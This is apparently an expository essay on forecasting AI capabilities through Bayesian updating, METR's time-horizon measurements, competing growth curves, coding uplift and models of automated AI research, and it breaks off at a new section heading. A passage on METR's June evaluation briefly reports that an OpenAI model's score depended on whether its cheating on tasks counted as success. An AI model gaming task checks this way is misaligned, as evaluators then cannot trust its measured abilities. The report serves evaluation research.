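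The stages were a thought experiment and moved faster than Kokotajlo's own median forecast of AGI in 2027. His yearly forecasts from about the same time put a 15% chance on AGI arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so he gave a 55% chance to there being no AGI so far. Someone who thought AGI impossible before 2027 gave that outcome 100%, so it should multiply the odds favoring Kokotajlo over that forecaster by only 0.55.

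Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a narrower event to bet on. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine learning experiments but didn't write code. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. So Kokotajlo put the chance of success within four years above 50%. If Erdil thought the chance was the same every year, he put it below 17% for the first four years. Success within four years would therefore favour Kokotajlo's view by at least about three to one.

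By early 2025, Cotra had shortened her timelines substantially because agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks of a few hours. But she had also expected agents to book flights and restaurants before they could handle hour-long coding tasks, and no booking agent worked well enough for her to use. She took this as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo hardly updated on it, because he had expected useful assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

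### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, replaces descriptions such as "really good agents" with a number. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. When METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task. An agent attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.

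METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the formula gives one half when t equals h), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that METR's highest estimate of h for a model released by April 2026 was 17.4 hours, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These imply a β of about 0.8. The model would then have a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 34% chance on a 40-hour task.

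Tadepalli cites a simpler theory in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each unit of human working time. A model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours, well above the measured 3.1 hours. So length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for an agent. METR's results for GPT-5 also show this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

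Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. The agent also can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, and most jobs depend on context that a newcomer lacks. Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. A METR researcher who helped develop the method reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those on METR's tasks, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly.

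### Doubling times and the newest measurements

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. The current suite of 228 tasks gives these rates.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks made progress look considerably faster. Estimates of task length are least certain for the longest tasks. People have completed timed runs of only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and if METR's staff consistently misjudge the length of the others, part of the recent acceleration could be an estimation error.

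ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in the long-run rate of improvement than in any one model's horizon.

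These measurements also help to explain AutoGPT's failure. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of testing software. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 with the other, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 289 and 270. Changing the software never altered a horizon by much more than half, but changing the model from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 raised it at least 30-fold. This strongly favours the view that AutoGPT failed because GPT-4 was too weak. Better text prediction may not account for all of the later improvement, because developers also used reinforcement learning to train later models on coding and mathematics. Agency may therefore have needed its own training, though it didn't need a new kind of AI.

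In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. It solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By March, she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

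Later measurements became harder to interpret. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). At one doubling every 131 days, that gap represents over a year and a half of progress.

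In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is well below her revised forecast.

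The result can also be used to check the three trends. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, they predict about 15, 26 and 55 hours for a model released in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released. Forty hours is between the predictions of the two faster trends. The check is rough because the tasks changed, and forecasters still dispute whether the doubling time is shrinking.

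Cotra doubts that horizons will stay meaningful once they reach several weeks. Debugging a single error is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a year usually consists of many shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could split up a large project and assign the pieces to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, because agents are cheap and can keep far more detailed records than people do.

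### Large tasks that agents can check themselves

METR's suite may greatly understate what agents can do on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if the agent's budget matched the cost of a human doing the same work. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, but he had expected only about four times.

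The gap is this large because of how agents work on these tasks. An agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat this for a very long time. In the simple model of AutoGPT, one uncorrected error ruined the whole task, but mistakes matter less here because repeated testing exposes them.

Greenblatt tried this with his own software for coordinating several agents. He gave it two projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was of low quality, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. On an AI research task that required improving something people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at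 finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

They did better on small safety research projects. The system could handle relatively straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks, and its biggest weakness was poor judgment about what was worth doing. This comes fairly close to the event that Kokotajlo and Erdil bet on, with more than a year left before the earliest possible deadline. But Greenblatt is an experienced researcher who built the system himself, and Kokotajlo wanted assistants that someone who doesn't code could use.

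These results led Greenblatt to raise his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. In August 2025, he had updated toward later automation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*. He had thought 8-hour horizons possible by then, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

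### Measuring coding uplift

Agents that complete benchmark tasks may still do little to help the people who use them. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, measures that help more directly. According to Malo and colleagues, a 2025 randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early that year slowed experienced developers working on code they knew well. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons don't cover this situation, because they give people and agents equally little background.

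In this kind of trial, researchers randomly choose the tasks on which a developer may use AI. The design has a selection problem that grows as the tools improve. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks three times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If every task takes an hour without AI, the average with AI falls to 40 minutes, an uplift of 1.5. But developers who don't want to risk doing the tasks AI speeds up by hand may keep them out of the trial. If they keep out all of those tasks, the researchers will find no uplift. METR (2026) points to another approach, which uses transcripts of coding agents at work to estimate the time saved.

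Records of activity have the opposite weakness, since activity can rise without much more work getting finished. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public code changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. They also cite research that found AI had a smaller effect on completed projects and releases than on individual code changes.

Reports from AI companies' own staff cover the work that matters most for forecasts, but outsiders can't check them. In early 2025, Cotra's impression was that AI was making people 5% to 30% more productive. By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic also sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. But Tadepalli notes that the company published only totals,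 so other researchers can't use the individual ratings.

Coding uplift and research uplift can differ widely. If coding takes up a share c of a researcher's time and AI makes it u times as fast, the researcher's overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/u}$$

If coding is 40% of a researcher's work (c) and AI makes it 10 times as fast (u), the overall speed-up is 1.6. Even instant coding would raise it only to 1.7. By the same formula, a researcher can become 12 times as productive only if AI speeds up at least 92% of their work. So either AI already helps with much more than coding, or the staff reports are too high, or researchers have changed what they do. The last explanation is plausible, since Greenblatt made up for his agents' poor judgment by having them do a lot of extra low-value work. The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift as an input to its forecasting model, so errors in measuring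 uplift also affect the forecast dates.

### Weakness on open-ended research

METR's November update included tasks that test judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

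In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models as agents on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Staff graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and recycle existing ideas, and they struggled to tell which findings were important.

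Both organisations found that agents do much better on tasks where a program can check the answer. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because the model did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Training methods probably explain part of this difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear. Greenblatt thinks that judgment improves mainly through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that this advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgment is improving but will take longer than coding did.

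### Combining results that disagree

A forecaster who treats AI as having one overall difficulty can't easily explain agents that complete months of programming but can't design a useful evaluation. Giving coding and research judgment separate difficulties makes this easier. The two likelihood columns in the table below give the chance of seeing strong coding agents and the chance of seeing poor research judgment by late 2026. All the numbers are illustrative.

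| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of strong coding | Likelihood of poor judgment | Posterior | Chance that AI automates AI research by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Coding easy, judgment hard | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Coding hard, judgment easy | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Both hard | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Someone who treats difficulty as a single parameter considers only "both easy" and "both hard". Starting from equal odds, they end up 67% confident that AI is easy, even though the two results had only an 18% chance if it is. The same results had an 81% chance if coding is easy and judgment is hard, six times their average chance under the single-difficulty view, so the probability of that combination rises from 20% to 63%.

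The forecast for automated AI research falls only from 31% to 30% because the good news about coding and the bad news about judgment almost cancel out. The forecaster's view of the obstacles has still changed a great deal. The figures in the last column are held fixed here, but Greenblatt raised his own forecast partly because he thinks strong coding agents could themselves speed up AI research, which would raise those figures.

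METR's time horizons, Greenblatt's projects and the Mythos 5.2 evaluation mostly concern software with checkable results, so the table treats them as one observation.

The evidence about judgment is thinner, and agents with sound judgment might still fail these tests because they lack background that staff have. Epoch AI's employees know their organisation's aims, data and past mistakes, and METR's researchers know which evaluations they need. If missing background makes poor results 60% likely when judgment is easy, instead of 20%, the probability of "coding easy, judgment hard" rises only to 42%, and the forecast for automated AI research increases to 43%. Repeating the tests with agents that have had months of access to an organisation's records would help show whether poor results come from weak judgment or missing background.

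The same table can indicate which future results would change the forecast most. Suppose a new coding record has a 95% chance of occurring if coding is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Seeing that record would raise the forecast from 30% to 33%. Suppose instead that METR's researchers find a set of AI-designed evaluations useful, a result that had an 80% chance if judgment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. That would raise the forecast to 54%.

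## Observations that fit several growth curves equally well

Coding results can keep improving for years without showing which growth curve they follow. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would reveal its value. When two values of a parameter give every possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no amount of data changes the prior odds. This is the case with Young's fair coin flips, which have the same probabilities whatever the hidden bit is.

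This problem is milder for growth curves. Steady and accelerating growth produce different results, but mostly in years that nobody has observed yet.

### Why more of the same data barely helps

Suppose researchers have measured AI time horizons for two years. The horizon may be doubling at a steady pace, or the pace may be accelerating, rising each year by 0.6 doublings per year. The best-fitting steady curve stays within 15% of the accelerating one over those two years. Four years after the measurements end, the accelerating curve is about 170 times higher than the steady one.

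The value of each measurement depends on the gap between the curves, Δ, and the typical measurement error, s, both counted in doublings. If the accelerating curve is right, each measurement adds on average

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}$$

to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in its favour. METR reports that its error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, which makes s about half a doubling. Within the two years, the average measurement then adds only 0.016, so it takes about 150 models to favour acceleration by 11 to 1. A single model released a year after the data end is worth as much, because the curves are 1.1 doublings apart by then.

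Running the same models on the same tasks again helps even less. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempts a task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent.

### Four curves through the same results

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested several growth curves on METR's results. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. A student's percentage on an exam depends partly on which questions the exam happened to include. Item response theory corrects for this by estimating an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question at the same time. Moss treats AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions:

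$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$$

Here P<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that model i completes task j, θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability, b<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty, and a<sub>j</sub> is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, and it includes a random part because tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

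Moss then modeled ability over time with each of four curves. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, and a quadratic means superexponential growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four predicted results that Moss had left out of the fit about equally well, but they lead to different dates.

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
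|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

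If the intervals are roughly bell-shaped, the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is under 1% on the straight line, about 70% on the power law and about 87% on the quadratic. A forecaster who gives the four curves equal weight gets 39%, while one who gives the straight line 70% and the others 10% each gets 16%. Neither forecaster had much reason to change those weights after seeing METR's results.

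Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so quoting it as a finding would only restate the initial belief.

The results do limit some parameters. Under the straight-line model, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law allows for slower-than-exponential growth, but Moss found no support for that. All of these intervals are too narrow, because Moss treated the human completion times as exact.

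A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only recent models, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since GPT-2 in 2019. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fit about equally well. The longer record has a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves follows that kink closely.

### The dispute over 80% reliability

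Moss also argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what an 80% horizon means, which can be either of two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the model completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate by more than unusually easy ones raise it.

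Moss put the typical horizon of a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5 at about 110 minutes and its marginal horizon at about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition because it fits the success curve to every task of a given length, including hard ones. Moss accepted that METR doesn't compute the typical horizon, but doubted that it computes the marginal one either.

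A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the marginal definition. His 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter than METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks that no one had been timed completing. METR's staff estimate the length of those tasks, often badly, and Moss's model treats the errors as real differences in difficulty.

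The choice of definition affects the forecast less than the choice of curve does. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% reliability by 10 months on the quadratic and 20 months on the straight line. On the marginal definition, the two curves give dates 44 months apart.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Growth on their curve was fastest on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, and slowed afterwards.

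The fitted curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, however, so the few models with the longest horizons determine the result. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 188 to the total squared error. GPT-4's horizon is just under four minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add less than 16. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

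Early data also carry little information about where an S-curve will level off. If γ is the ceiling and x is time measured from the turning point in suitable units, the horizon is

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-x}} = \gamma e^{x}\left(1-\frac{h}{\gamma}\right)$$

The term γe<sup>x</sup> is exponential growth, and the curve falls short of it by the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, the shortfall becomes obvious only at about half the ceiling, which is the curve's turning point. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves, since small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

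Later measurements provide a test. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point, so a curve that passes close to its measurement of 137 minutes has to level off below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. METR had published this measurement in December 2025, but the model isn't among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used.

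Eleven days after their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR later left out the public tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. It fell to 5 hours 9 minutes when METR also corrected for errors in task length and allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Even that is above the ceiling. By September, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person a working week, so the curve with a turning point in June 2025 is wrong.

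Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model, with an inflection point in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. Until early July 2026, the combined curve stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-5, that pace gives a horizon of about seven hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February. The same measurements therefore count against both the plateau and the slow exponential it was meant to replace.

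The two-part model still helps explain past growth. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points produces nearly exponential growth, which levels off only after the last turning point. A steady trend could therefore consist of separate breakthroughs, each arriving as the previous one runs out. Someone who expects more breakthroughs and someone who thinks reasoning was the last one would have made the same predictions for years.

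Plateau hypotheses should still lose some probability each time growth continues, as the new-ideas view does when no stall appears. A forecaster who moves the turning point later after each failed prediction, without lowering the probability of a plateau, would be ignoring this evidence.

### How much easier each doubling gets

The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. It can be written as d, the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. If d is 1, growth is exponential. Below 1 it is superexponential, and above 1 it slows. If the first doubling takes T<sub>1</sub>, then n doublings take

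$$T_1\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T<sub>1</sub>/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, and the first doubling takes 4.3 months. It counts 125 years as 250,000 working hours and leaves out any further speed-up from AI doing research.

| d | Horizon at end of 2027 | Horizon at end of 2028 | Time to a 125-year horizon |
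|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 940 hours | Past 125 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.92 | 610 hours | 13,000 hours | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 450 hours | 3,100 hours | 4.5 years |
| 1.1 | 350 hours | 1,400 hours | 8.3 years |

At the end of 2027, the highest and lowest horizons differ by a factor of less than three, although the dates when the horizon reaches 125 years are more than six years apart. The first doubling time is also uncertain. With d at 1 and a first doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon at the end of 2027 would be about 720 hours, more than in the 0.92 row. A forecaster who saw a horizon of 700 hours couldn't tell whether growth was accelerating or had been a little faster all along.

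In the full AI Futures model, changing d alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Because the data constrain d so weakly, the forecast depends heavily on arguments about its value.

The main argument for a value of d below 1 is that AGI should be able to complete tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. METR's Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note on the simpler model, considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential. The argument doesn't establish when that change will happen or what d is. It also depends on agents being able to repair their mistakes, since even a tiny chance of a fatal error at each step would keep the horizon finite.

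Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, which could be the start of continuing acceleration or a single change of pace. *METR Time Horizons* favours a temporary speed-up as developers move spending into reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that shift is largely complete. METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so neither the expected slowdown nor a clear further acceleration had appeared by late 2026.

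Anthropic's internal data also fit more than one growth curve. METR ruled out a single jump in capability with no change in pace, and its main estimate was that growth became 1.9 times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the data well. Forecasts based on these two figures move further apart with every year of extrapolation.

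### A model that leaves out time horizons

Kwa's simpler model avoids d entirely. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and predicts the share of AI research and development that AI can automate. Progress in software efficiency, S, follows

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the work doubles the labour available for each of them. A higher β means that improvements get harder to find faster, and α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The automated share depends on effective compute, C × S:

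$$f = \frac{1}{1+(E/CS)^{v}}$$

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v controls how quickly automation rises after that.

METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and a rough version of the calculation gives a similar date. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026 and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints of these ranges, 37.5% and 2.85, reaching 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year and would reach the required level by late 2031. The full model also includes slower compute growth after 2029 and research sped up by AI.

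Kwa made several choices that push the forecast date later. In his model, AI never automates all of the work, faster progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others, and research judgment isn't a separate skill. Even so, he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Kwa's results are less sensitive to any single parameter, but this doesn't mean he has better data. He calls his parameter values educated guesses. The two that matter most are β and v, and v is hard to estimate from past data because AI automated hardly any research before 2025. For the same reason, Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years.

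The simpler model lets researchers measure f more directly. It assumes AI makes researchers 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so Kwa suggests estimating f from trials, transcripts of coding agents and surveys of AI companies' staff. Anthropic employees' informal reports of a twelvefold gain by autumn 2026 would put f at 92%. Even if f started at 50% in January, reaching 92% in nine months would require 1/v to be about 0.8, assuming software efficiency grows fivefold a year. With 25-fold growth, 1/v would still be about 1.3, below Kwa's lowest value of 1.5. Either the staff greatly overestimate the gain or automation is rising faster than his prior allowed.

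### When longer tasks stop being proportionally harder

A time horizon depends on the tasks as well as on the AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling in the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was almost flat between two and 30 minutes.

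They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. After rescaling, their ability estimates nearly match METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. But they see no reason to expect the same relationship between task length and difficulty to continue on new tasks longer than a day.

If the relationship between task length and difficulty changes, the growth curve will change too. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit every four months, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty up to 30 hours but only half a unit beyond that. The horizon, meaning the length of tasks AI can complete, would double every four months until it reached 30 hours and every two months after that. Someone looking only at the horizon would conclude that AI progress had sped up, although ability had grown at a constant rate. If each doubling beyond 30 hours instead added more than one unit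 of difficulty, the same steady improvement would look like a slowdown.

So d partly describes the task collection. Researchers can't determine the shape of growth from horizons on METR's harder November tasks unless they also check how difficulty rises with length on those tasks. Ability scores don't need to be converted into human time, but they make it harder to say what an AI can do.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

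The older METR suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so success on its tasks is weak evidence for distinguishing between much longer horizons. Under the success curve from METR's method with a slope of 0.8, a model with a 20-hour horizon completes a 30-hour task 42% of the time, and a model with a 100-hour horizon does so 72% of the time. Each success therefore multiplies the odds of the longer horizon by 1.7. With horizons of 400 and 2,000 hours, which also differ by a factor of five, the success rates are 89% and 97%, and each success multiplies the odds by only 1.09.

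As models approach the limit of the test tasks, results on easy tasks affect the estimate too much. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The original failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and there were no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct it.

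In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but they can't have been strong evidence against a much larger one, because a more capable model would also have done well on those tasks.

A result such as "at least 16 hours" is strong evidence against an S-curve with a ceiling of four and a half hours. It doesn't help to choose between exponential and superexponential growth if both predict horizons well above 16 hours. A test near the limit of what it can measure therefore rules out slow progress more easily than fast progress, and a forecaster who treats such a lower bound as an exact measurement will underestimate how fast AI is improving.

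A test can also fail to separate hypotheses because it is too hard. If every model scores zero, as on METR's evaluation-design task, nobody can tell whether models are improving quickly towards a useful design or not improving at all. Partial scores would help, such as rating each design by how much work a researcher would need to do to make it usable.

### Choosing observations that would separate the curves

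Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, describes a slow and a fast future and looks for the differences between them. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI hasn't transformed the world by 2035. Even in the fast scenario, Newman struggles to see AGI arriving before the end of 2028.

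Both scenarios include impressive results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so new records there are weak evidence for either one. The scenarios differ more on work without clear right answers, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's scattered internal documents. They also differ on whether agents can stay on course for many hours, resist scams and gain users beyond early adopters. In the fast scenario, Newman expected major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

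Results by late 2026 only partly match the slow scenario. It predicted that AI would have special difficulty with problems that take people more than a few hours, but agents now handle software problems that take people far longer. It also predicted that training on checkable problems would generalise poorly to other work, which fits the weak results on research judgment. Another software record would do little to settle how well such training generalises.

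Newman also expects the fast scenario to need at least one breakthrough a year comparable to reasoning models, and the slow one to get one every few years. Ge and colleagues leave the same question open. If breakthroughs arrive at random, averaging one a year in the fast scenario and one every three years in the slow one, the chance of seeing none in two years is 14% in the fast scenario and 51% in the slow one. Two years without a breakthrough would therefore cut the odds of the fast scenario relative to the slow one to about a quarter of what they were. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough, or each could choose a definition that favours their own view.

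Work inside AI companies is another possible test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given real-world horizon by about five doublings, or 22 months at 4.3 months per doubling, but it wouldn't show that growth was slowing.

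Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. A widening gap would be better evidence of slower progress in real work, but five months is short. The comparison uses 80% horizons, and Moss's two definitions of these give values that differ by a factor of 22 for a single model. A longer internal series, scored the same way throughout, would be more informative.

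Forecasters can compare possible observations by writing conditional forecasts in advance: what they would believe if the answer to a question turned out to be yes, and what they would believe if it were no. If the probability of yes is p, the average squared change in the forecast is

$$p(1-p)\,(F_{\text{yes}}-F_{\text{no}})^2$$

where F<sub>yes</sub> and F<sub>no</sub> are the two conditional forecasts. A question scores poorly if its answer is almost certain or if both answers lead to similar forecasts.

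In the earlier example with separate difficulties for coding and research judgment, the forecast for automated AI research started at 30%. A new coding record was 85% likely and would raise the forecast to 33%, while the lack of one would lower it to about 12%. A set of AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers found useful was 28% likely and would raise the forecast to 54%, while failure to produce one would lower it to 21%. The square root of the formula gives a typical change of about 7 percentage points for the coding question and 15 for the evaluation question.

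## How one shared unknown links separate milestones

Many AI forecasts will come true only if several conditions are met, such as better algorithms, enough chips and enough electricity. If these conditions all depend on the same unknown, they tend to be met or missed together. News about one then changes the odds of the others, and multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

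### Ten steps with a 60% chance each

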